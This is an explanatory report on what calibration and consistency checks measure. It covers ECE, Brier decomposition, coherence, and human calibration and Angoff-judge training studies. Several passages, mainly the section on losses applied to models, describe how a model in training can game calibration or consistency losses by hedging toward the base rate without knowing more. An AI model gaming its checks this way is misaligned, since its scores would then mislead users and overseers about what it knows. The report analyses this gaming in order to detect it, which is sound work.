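# How experts and AI models learn to pass consistency and calibration checks without knowing more

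## What do consistency and calibration checks measure, and what do they miss?

Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts make probability judgments, which are numbers that state how likely an event or a claim is. AI models now make them too, as forecasts or as confidence in their own answers. A single judgment is hard to score, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain, so researchers test many judgments together. In this report, an assessor is any person or model that gives probabilities, ratings or answers for others to judge. A consistency check compares an assessor's answers with one another, and a calibration check compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happen or the claims are true. Trainers also give the results to people as advice and use them to train models. Scores then tend to rise, but it is often unclear whether the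 assessor has learned anything.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a doctor gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being male, the estimate will match the outcomes year after year, because about half of all newborns are boys. But it doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether to expect a boy or a girl. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) uses this example, from the psychologists Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky, to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which are easy to confuse.

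Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. For example, of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30% probability, 30% should happen in the long run (Dawid, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*). Discrimination, often called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. The doctor has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Stone and Opel add a colleague who is poorly calibrated but has some discrimination. This colleague makes extreme predictions such as "100% a boy" and is often wrong, but still identifies boys better than chance.

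Calibration without discrimination is useful when only totals matter. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, says that calibration tells you "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That is enough for a gambler who places the same bet at the same odds many times, or for an official who uses the doctor's 50% to plan places at single-sex schools. Anyone who has to treat individual cases differently also needs discrimination.

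A weaker standard, sometimes also called calibration, requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls this global balance. If half of a doctor's patients were ill and she tossed a coin for each one, giving a 90% chance of illness for heads and 10% for tails, her forecasts would meet this standard because they average 50%, but they would be badly wrong at both values. Below, "calibration" always means the stricter standard, in which forecasts match frequencies at each value.

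For language models the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap between average confidence and hit rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · |hit rateₖ − average confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, and N is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap for that bin is 0.20.

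ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that most of the confidence values language models state fall on two or three numbers, such as 95 and 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20. A deeper weakness is that the doctor's trick also works on ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where accuracy is high, a predictor that reports uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, but its user can't tell from the stated confidence which answers to recheck.

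### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures more than ECE does. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assessor gets the best expected score if and only if it reports its true judgment. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this definition to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. If an assessor believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports p, its expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. ECE gives no such incentive to be honest. An assessor whose 70% and 30% beliefs are accurate gets an ECE of zero by stating them, but it also gets zero by always saying 50% if half the events occur.

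The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance

Siegert gives the formulas in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Forecasts with the same stated value pₖ form a group, fₖ is how often the events in that group occur, and b is the overall frequency, or base rate. Calibration error is the weighted average of (fₖ − pₖ)². Discrimination is the weighted average of (fₖ − b)², which grows as the event frequencies differ more between groups. Outcome variance is b(1 − b), the score of someone who always states the base rate.

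If half the events in a set occur, the outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An assessor gives half of these events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. Of the events at 90%, 70% occur, and of those at 10%, 30% do, so the assessor leans the right way 70% of the time. In the higher group, calibration error is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 and discrimination is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The lower group gives the same figures. The total score is calibration error minus discrimination plus outcome variance, or 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25. The assessor has real knowledge but scores no better than the doctor. The table shows some ways the assessor might change.

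| What the assessor says | How often it is on the right side | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% (the start) | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Always 50% | takes no side | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% or 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% or 10%, after study | 85% | 0.0025 | 0.1225 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 85% or 15%, after study | 85% | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 | 0 |

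Switching to 50% for every answer lowers the calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to zero but leaves the Brier score unchanged. This is *cosmetic improvement*: a better score on a check, with no gain in knowledge or in the accuracy of the answers. Someone who looked only at ECE would miss that the answers have become less informative, because they no longer separate likely from unlikely events. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that when two forecasters have the same Brier score, as in the first two rows, neither can beat the other on both calibration and discrimination.

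Saying 70% or 30% is *better reporting*, meaning that the assessor expresses the same knowledge in more accurate probabilities. It has learned nothing about the events, only how far to trust its hunches, and its Brier score falls to 0.21. This helps anyone who must decide whether a risk is worth taking. Siegert shows that calibration error equals the amount by which the score would fall if the forecaster replaced each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened, here 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04.

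*Better knowledge* takes study or new evidence. An assessor that learns enough to be right 85% of the time, and states 85% confidence, scores 0.1275. Most of the improvement comes from the learning, since the assessor would still have scored 0.13 if it had kept its old habit of saying 90% or 10%.

Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, say that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. Engineers make this kind of correction with temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by one fixed number before turning them into probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged.

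A fall in calibration error doesn't always mean better reporting. The retreat to 50% lowers the error without improving the reports. Nor does a rise in discrimination always mean better knowledge, because the discrimination term measures what the answers convey, which may be less than the assessor knows. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two equally common kinds of event, one occurring 90% of the time and the other 10%. A predictor that says 50% for everything is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 is chance that nobody with the same evidence could remove, and 0.16 is information in the evidence that the constant answer leaves out. If the predictor could tell the two kinds apart all along and said 50% only out of caution, switching to 90% and 10% would raise its discrimination from 0 to 0.16 without its learning anything.

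A high discrimination score can also be an artefact of arithmetic. Stone and Opel cite earlier work showing that an assessor who uses more distinct probability values gets a higher score with no gain in true ability. In the extreme case, if a guesser gives a different random decimal for every event, each group holds a single event and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. With a 50% base rate, the formula then returns 0.25, the same score a perfect forecaster would get. Calibration error becomes very large at the same time, so the Brier score does not improve. Broad bins guard against this problem but can introduce a small mismatch, because the three parts calculated from binned forecasts may not add up exactly to the original Brier score.

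Studies of people and studies of models often differ in what the assessor judges, which may be an event in the world ("this child is a boy") or the assessor's own answer ("I am right"). Scored the second way, the assessor who says 90% or 10% has one level of confidence, 90%, and one hit rate, 70%. Its calibration error is still 0.04 and its Brier score still 0.25, but discrimination drops to zero and the variance term becomes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance term, which was supposed to describe the outside world, now depends on what the assessor knows. The psychologist Yates and colleagues therefore recommended in 1998 that assessors judge outside events where possible, and Stone and Opel designed their own experiment that way. Most language-model studies cannot follow this advice, because the model is judging whether its own answer is correct. Those studies need to report accuracy alongside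 any calibration figure, and in them "discrimination" means telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

Language models show the same pattern as the doctor. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals on the same 842 test questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The confidence that the models put into words had a low ECE because it stayed near that base rate. A signal based on the models' behaviour had a worse ECE, about 0.07, but it had twice the discrimination and the best Brier score of the three, 0.1465, so choosing by ECE would have meant picking the less useful signal.

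ECE is still the usual metric. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) suggests that so much effort goes into calibration partly because its counterpart, which the paper calls refinement error, is less well known and hard to estimate.

### Coherence

Calibration checks need outcomes, which can take years to arrive or never arrive. Consistency checks don't need outcomes because they test coherence, the agreement of a set of answers with the rules of logic and probability. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, lists three such rules: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the separate possibilities sum to one, and the probability that either of two incompatible things is true equals the sum of their probabilities. It follows that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The paper contrasts coherence with correspondence, meaning accuracy about the world.

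The two can come apart completely. Ask an assessor for the capital of Australia, through four statements:

| Statement | Truth | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Sydney | false | 90% | 20% |
| It is not Sydney | true | 10% | 70% |
| It is Sydney or Melbourne | false | 95% | 15% |
| It is neither Sydney nor Melbourne | true | 5% | 80% |

Assessor A is fully coherent. Its probabilities for each statement and its denial sum to 100%, and it rates "Sydney or Melbourne" likelier than Sydney alone, as it must. But the capital is Canberra, so all four answers are on the wrong side of 50%, and its Brier score is 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everything. Assessor B has a Brier score of 0.05, even though it breaks the rules three times. Its answers about Sydney sum to 90%, the other pair sums to 95%, and it rates "Sydney or Melbourne" less likely than Sydney alone.

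A set of answers based on one false belief can therefore pass every consistency check, provided the assessor applies that belief consistently. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, and assessor A would presumably expect the same.

The doctor's uninformative answer also passes the simplest check, since 50% for "a boy" and 50% for "not a boy" sum to one. Checks that link more statements are harder to pass by always answering 50%. An assessor who gives 50% to Sydney, 50% to Melbourne and 50% to "Sydney or Melbourne" fails because the first two should add up to the third, but Assessor A still passes.

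Incoherence still matters, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we can learn that without knowing which. Coherentization replaces a set of answers with the nearest set that obeys the probability rules. It has a kind of mathematical guarantee, related to a theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) that compares incoherent forecasts with their rivals. But if the original answers are badly mistaken, the nearest coherent set usually is too.

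### Feedback to a person and a loss applied to a model

People improve on these checks through feedback. In Stone and Opel's experiment on judging the period of artworks, for instance, students heard what calibration means, spent a few minutes reviewing a graph of their own answers with an experimenter, and knew that the three most accurate would each win $20. A model improves through a loss, a formula that turns its output into a penalty. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. A consistency loss penalises a model for contradicting itself, and a calibration loss penalises it when its confidence does not match how often it is right.

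If there are several ways to improve a score on a consistency or calibration check, rewarding the score does not favour learning more over the others. For example, when half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, giving every question a probability of 50% does as well on a pure calibration loss as careful study would, with less effort.

People and models also differ in how they learn to pass these checks. A person gets a handful of feedback sessions, while a model may go through many thousands of adjustments, enough to find and entrench a shortcut that no student would discover in an afternoon. A person usually understands what the check is for and can refuse an answer that scores well but makes no sense. A model may be able to describe the purpose of calibration very well, but training adjusts its parameters to reduce the penalty whether or not that understanding plays any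 part. A forecaster may hedge deliberately to protect a record, or may have unintentionally taken the advice to avoid extreme numbers too far. For a model in training, intent is often impossible to establish, and the score is calculated the same way regardless.

The effect of a calibration penalty depends on what else the loss contains. The ordinary losses for training classifiers, cross-entropy and squared error, are proper scoring rules, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that with unlimited data their minimum is a perfectly calibrated model. If a calibration penalty is added to the Brier score, an assessor who is right 70% of the time still does best by reporting 70% or 30%, because those reports give the lowest available Brier score and no calibration error. If the penalty is used without the Brier score, always reporting 50% does equally well. People's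 incentives likewise depend on whether a prize goes to the most accurate forecaster or the best-calibrated one. Real training stops well short of the ideal minimum, however, so even a sound loss does not show what a model has learned. To find that out, researchers need a held-out check, one that played no part in the feedback or the training.

"Gaming" here means raising the score on a check without knowing more, whether or not anyone intends it. It would count as gaming, for example, if the doctor had started with honest but overconfident guesses and drifted to 50% after a year of well-meant feedback.

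## What does calibration feedback change in human forecasters?

Calibration feedback shows people how their stated confidence compares with how often they were right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example. Someone who feels 80% sure discovers that such answers are right only 65% of the time, and from then on reports that feeling more accurately, as 65%. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision-makers, says calibration can be trained through habit, feedback and repetition. Experiments over more than forty years consistently show that feedback can change the numbers people give, often within an hour, but they provide much less evidence that people learn when to be confident and when not to be.

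### The first round of feedback does most of the work

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and give the probability that each answer was right, over 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, as Stone and Opel describe it, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going through the participant's scores and a graph of stated confidence against hit rate. Calibration improved considerably, but discrimination did not. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first feedback, and a second experiment with three sessions gave the same pattern.

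The speed suggests that people had learned to be less confident in general. One graph can show people that they are too sure of themselves, while learning which answers to doubt would presumably take longer. The training carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so becoming more cautious overall could only have made them worse on those tasks.

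Between three months and a year later, the same researchers tested 15 of their trainees on 500 questions about city populations, distances and historical dates. Some of the trainees had seen these questions before, but never the answers. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts were psychologists and assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence, including the two researchers. The training at first appeared to have lasted. The trainees' calibration error was 0.0055, less than half the untrained group's 0.0118. The trainees claimed to be certain of 9.6% of their answers and got 96% of those right, while the untrained group claimed certainty for 22.4% and got 85% of those right.

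The result looks weaker once the questions are split by difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. To measure it, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in the share of correct answers. The ideal ratio is 1, but the untrained group scored 0.37 and the trainees 0.30, so training had not made anyone better at noticing difficulty. It seems to have lowered confidence overall. The researchers estimated that untrained people's confidence would match their accuracy on a test where they got about 78% right, and trainees' confidence on one where they got 63% right. The trainees got about two thirds of the answers right on this test, as they had at the end of their training, and the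 researchers concluded that they may just have been "lucky" in the difficulty of the test.

The eight experts had no feedback training but knew that people are usually overconfident, and all of them were underconfident. They got 75% of the answers right with an average confidence of 68%, and their calibration error was no better than the untrained group's. Their confidence did track question difficulty more closely, with a ratio of 0.60, though nobody had measured them before they took up the subject. Sarah Lichtenstein, who had run the training study, was less hopeful two years later, when she and Kadane wrote in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

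### Feedback on confidence against lessons in the subject

Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback directly with teaching. They showed 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks before training and another 100 afterwards. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods, such as Renaissance rather than Medieval. Half the slides were hard (an earlier group of students had got about 60% of them right) and half were easy (about 80%).

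Between the two tests, 29 students received feedback on their calibration. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods and got a handout listing the features of each. They also practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

| Group and slides | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
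|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56% → 58% | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73% → 75% | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.19 → 0.18 |
| Art lecture, hard | 57% → 71% | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| Art lecture, easy | 74% → 81% | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| No training, hard | 58% → 60% | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.29 → 0.27 |
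| No training, easy | 75% → 79% | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 0.17 → 0.15 |

On the hard slides, calibration feedback cut overconfidence by almost half but did not raise discrimination. The Brier score fell, so the students seem to have reported their confidence more accurately. But the untrained students also improved a little on the second test, and the evidence that the feedback group improved more is weak. Its overconfidence fell significantly more than the untrained group's only on the hard slides, and only barely (p = 0.05). On the same slides, the difference in calibration error just missed significance (p = 0.07). The feedback group's Brier score did not improve significantly more on either kind of slide.

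Feedback lowered overconfidence by 0.082 on the hard slides and by 0.064 on the easy ones, although the students had started with more than four times as much overconfidence on the hard slides. If they had learned to match their confidence to what they knew, their overconfidence would have fallen much more on the hard slides. Instead it fell by a similar amount on both, which was too little for the hard slides and slightly too much for the easy ones, where the students ended up mildly underconfident.

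The students were also following their trainers' advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. After training, the feedback group rarely answered 0% or 100% and mostly gave values between 30% and 70%. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answer, and these were generally their worst-calibrated answers. At any given probability, though, the feedback group's hit rates were only slightly closer to the stated probability. Its members had mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, which is sensible for someone who gets 58% of the slides right, but if someone who can recognise a Classical statue did the same, their answers would convey less information.

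Unlike the feedback, the lecture increased students' knowledge. On the hard slides it raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination. On the easy slides, however, it nearly tripled overconfidence. Stone and Opel think the handout partly caused this, because it presented the features of each period as firm rules, and students who had learned them expected to get nearly everything right. They compare this with a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists grew steadily more confident as they read more about a patient, while their accuracy barely changed.

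Telling people only which answers were right can raise or lower their confidence. In a 1987 experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who heard the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, people who learned the answers on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. In both cases, people seem to have adjusted their general confidence to how well they thought they were doing.

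### Rounder and fewer numbers

Feedback can also change how people use the probability scale. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) asked people to forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Before each of the last three sessions, some forecasters learned only the results, while one group also received feedback on its calibration and another on its discrimination. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the forecasters' overall tendency to give events too high a probability. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Discrimination feedback had little more effect than the results alone, which had almost none.

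All the groups that received feedback on their performance moved from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.65, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7. Those given feedback on their calibration or discrimination also used fewer different values.

This habit can improve a calibration score without making the forecasts better, because measured calibration error grows when a forecaster uses each value only a few times. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads 55 forecasts over 20 different values, chance alone produces a calibration error of about 0.07 for typical probabilities. With eight values, the error is about 0.03. Measured discrimination falls by roughly the same amount, so the Brier score hardly changes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff knew of the problem and grouped similar probabilities together before calculating calibration error. Stone and Opel avoided it by letting students answer only in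 steps of ten percentage points.

But at least some of the gain in Benson and Önkal's study was probably real, because the switch to rounder and fewer numbers cannot fully explain it. Forecasters who received feedback on their discrimination made the same switch, yet their performance changed little. Calibration feedback also reduced forecasters' tendency to give probabilities that were too high on average, and the number of different values they use has little effect on that tendency.

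Using rounder numbers is gaming, intended or not, if the score rises only because each value now covers more forecasts. But it is also a reasonable way to report, because few people can tell a 63% chance from a 67% chance. The reader loses almost nothing, since rounding to the nearest ten percentage points raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025, even for a forecaster whose original figure was exactly right. Merging 60% and 90% into a cautious 70% would not be reasonable, because it throws away a distinction the forecaster could make.

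Forecasters can also raise their measured discrimination without getting better at it, by spreading their answers over more values. In a 1988 study by Sharp and colleagues, feedback seemed to improve discrimination but not calibration, the reverse of the usual finding. Stone and Opel suspect that anxiety about being evaluated led the participants to spread their answers in this way.

One experiment suggests that feedback can do more than improve calibration. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) asked people to forecast stock prices and gave one group an overall accuracy score with detailed information on calibration. A second group saw the outcomes in the same format as the forecasting task, and a third saw only the plain outcomes. Calibration improved in all three groups, but forecasting skill improved only in the first two. This is not proof of new knowledge, because a skill score can rise through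 better calibration alone. But the third group's calibration improved without a gain in skill, which suggests that the other two learned something more. Seeing how prices had moved may have taught them something about the market.

### Intelligence analysts and online volunteers

The strongest evidence that training merely lowers confidence comes from an experiment that included one task on which people were already too cautious. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. According to the forum post, the company's training webinar was essentially an abbreviated version of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's exercise. The course includes repeated tests with feedback and two techniques for adjusting an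 answer. In the first, the analyst chooses between winning a prize if the answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals the stated confidence. An analyst who prefers the wheel should lower that confidence. In the second, the analyst assumes the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

Both tests used questions about the populations of large cities. In one task, the analysts judged 20 statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other, they gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. On the ranges, they were heavily overconfident before the course and much better calibrated after it. On the true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

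Across the two tasks, the average error regardless of direction fell from 0.33 to 0.19 after the course. Average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.01, but it ended near zero because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on the other. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, although one would expect them to be if the course had sharpened their general sense of how much they know. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident. They point out that the training would have appeared highly effective if they had used only the ranges.

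Their study has no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice, though the researchers had matched the two sets of questions using results from an earlier experiment. The gain on the ranges is also hard to interpret, because the researchers scored a range only by whether it contained the true figure, and the course told analysts to start with extremely wide ranges. A range from zero to the population of the world would always be correct. One participant regularly entered figures above ten billion, though the results were much the same without this person. Analysts who widen a range that was too narrow are reporting more honestly, but a hit rate alone cannot show whether they have made it wider than their uncertainty justifies.

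The course materials may explain the one-sided effect, because they warn much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and imagining being wrong usually makes a person less sure. That may be the wrong lesson for this audience, since David Mandel and Alan Barnes found underconfidence when they earlier studied more than 2,000 real forecasts by intelligence analysts. The true-or-false task resembles such forecasts more closely than the ranges do.

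Feedback without a trainer may not even lower confidence by a useful amount. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another to choose the more populous of two cities and state their confidence. One group received no feedback, and people in a second group learned after each question whether they were right. People in a third group also received a score designed to be easy to understand, and learned after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been. Calibration did not improve in either feedback group. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were better calibrated but did not improve more.

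These experiments are far larger than the older ones, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a score on a screen is enough. They are compatible with the classic result, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees discussed their graphs with an experimenter, and Stone and Opel's students had to repeat their trainer's advice aloud. A smaller study suggests that software can sometimes help. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The researchers call the study exploratory, and their result depends on statistically matching participants.

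### When better reporting is worth having

Lowering a forecaster's confidence can still help whoever uses the forecasts. Suppose a flood would cost a shop owner $10,000 and moving the stock to safety costs $1,500, so moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 15%. An overconfident forecaster says 10% on days when the true chance is 30%, so the owner leaves the stock in place and loses an average of $3,000 on each of those days. If the forecaster learns from feedback to say 30% instead, the owner moves the stock and saves an average of $1,500 a day, although the forecaster knows no more about floods than before.

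The same cut in confidence does harm when the forecaster was already cautious. Suppose a flood is 5% likely and the forecaster already says 10%. If feedback teaches this forecaster to stay further from the extremes and say 20%, the owner pays $1,500 to avoid an expected loss of $500. Kelly and Mandel warn that overconfidence encourages people to take excessive risks, while underconfidence makes forecasts less informative. Anyone who buys calibration training therefore needs to know beforehand whether the forecasters are overconfident or underconfident, and on which kinds of question.

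Training that goes beyond calibration has a better record. The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament run for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Over four seasons, from 2011 to 2015, it asked its volunteers 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned them to a training group or a control group. The training took no more than an hour. It explained calibration and discrimination, and also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, revise a forecast in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases.

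The trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in every year, by 10% in the first year, then 12%, 6% and 7%. A second kind of training, which taught people to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases, did about as well in the first year, with an 11% advantage. The comparisons include only people who answered more than 30 questions in the year, about 210 to 400 people each time, so they provide little evidence about those who lost interest. But the questions were about real events whose outcomes nobody could look up in advance, and the Brier score rewards knowledge as well as honest reporting, so the gains were real improvements in forecasting.

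Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that training improved calibration by reducing overconfidence, as Kelly and Mandel report. Discrimination also improved, which feedback on calibration alone rarely achieves. The most likely reason is that the training led people to look for information. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the taught principles they had used in explaining a forecast, and those who had compared the event with similar past events were the most accurate. This is only a correlation, and better forecasters may simply have liked the method. In the first year, the trained group also revised its forecasts more often, which accounted for part of its advantage.

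The control group could also see its scores and ranking, so any advantage the trained forecasters had over it came from the lessons and the extra work, not from seeing their results.

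## What happens when experts are shown that their answers are inconsistent?

Consistency feedback, unlike calibration feedback, can be given without knowing the right answers, so it appeals to people who need expert judgment where those answers are hard to find. Exam boards use it when they set pass marks, and analysts use it when they help clients choose between options. Experts who learn that their answers conflict usually revise them to be consistent. Few experiments have checked whether the revised answers are closer to the truth, and their results are mixed.

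### Consistency feedback for exam judges

Many exam boards set pass marks with the Angoff method. A panel of subject experts, called judges, imagines candidates who are only just good enough to pass. For each question, or item, every judge estimates the percentage of these borderline candidates who would answer correctly. A judge's pass mark is the sum of their estimates, so if the estimates for a 50-item test average 62%, that judge's pass mark is 31. The panel recommends the average of its judges' pass marks.

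*The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (Harrison, 2013) tested consistency feedback in a randomised experiment. Thirty-six people with teaching experience rated 50 vocabulary items in three rounds. Between rounds, 18 of them received item-by-item feedback on how consistent their own ratings were, and the other 18 did a different task. The feedback group's consistency improved significantly more (p < 0.001). The journal version, *Non-numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure* (Harrison, 2015), also reports that the feedback contained no numbers and had a stronger effect after the first round than after the second. Calibration feedback follows the same pattern.

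The judges also came to agree more with one another. Between the first and third rounds, the unexplained share of the variation in ratings fell from 36% to 23%. The standard error of the pass mark, which measures how much the mark would vary from one panel to another, fell from 1.49 to 1.38. Harrison estimates that the feedback is worth as much as two extra judges.

None of these measures compares the ratings with how borderline candidates actually perform. Harrison concludes that feedback helps judges give ratings that fit their own idea of a borderline candidate, but that idea may be wrong. The Rasch model, a standard statistical model of exam results, shows what happens then. It puts the chance of a correct answer at eᵃ⁻ᵈ / (1 + eᵃ⁻ᵈ), where a is the candidate's ability and d is the item's difficulty. Suppose a judge imagines a borderline candidate who is one unit too able:

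| Item | Real borderline candidates | The judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 88% |
| Medium | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 27% | 50% |

The judge's ratings are perfectly consistent, because a single level of ability accounts for all three. But on a 50-item test with equal numbers of each kind, this judge would set the pass mark at about 35 instead of 25. If a whole panel made the same mistake, its members would also agree perfectly with one another.

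Harrison's feedback may still have made the ratings more accurate. Consistency indexes for the Angoff method often use measured item difficulties, and when they do, a warning about a rating also gives the judge a clue about how hard the item is. The experiment's results don't show whether judges learned about item difficulty in this way or only made their ratings more consistent.

Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* that arguments for a pass mark rely heavily on the judges' internal consistency because evidence from outside the judging process is hard to collect. However, Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) were able to check accuracy in *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method*. They estimated the true score for each item and found that experts were both more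 accurate and more reliable than non-experts. Accuracy and reliability went together in that study because the judges' expertise produced both, and consistency feedback doesn't supply expertise.

### Judges who see real results, and false ones

Exam boards often show judges how earlier candidates did on each item. In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, Novaković (2008) compared this with discussion alone. Seven judges rated two tests for a qualification in teaching exercise and fitness. For the first test, they discussed the items and could then change their ratings. For the second, they also saw the percentage of students who had answered each item correctly. Novaković compared their ratings with the results of borderline students, who had scored close to the pass mark.

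Discussion alone changed little. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the borderline students' results was 0.23 before the meeting and 0.19 after it. On the second test, where the judges also saw students' results, they made about twice as many changes, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The two tests are hard to compare directly because the judges' first ratings were already much better on the second. The results they saw also came from the same group of students that Novaković used as the benchmark (46 of the 117 counted as borderline), so they were told something close to the right answers. The judges gained real information about these items, but the higher correlation does not show that they would judge a new item any better.

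The judges learned less about how well borderline students would do overall. On the first test they recommended a pass mark of 21 out of 27, though borderline students averaged just under 18, and they kept that recommendation after discussion. On the second test they lowered their pass mark only from 20 to 19 after seeing the results, still well above the borderline students' average of 17.6. Like the judge in the table above, they were imagining a candidate who was better than borderline.

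*Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) reports two experiments in which judges for a medical licensing exam saw accurate data for some items and manipulated data for others. In both experiments, the judges shifted their estimates substantially towards the data, whether or not the data were accurate. A check on how well ratings agree with the data would have shown an improvement for both kinds of item, although the judges were moving away from the truth on the manipulated ones.

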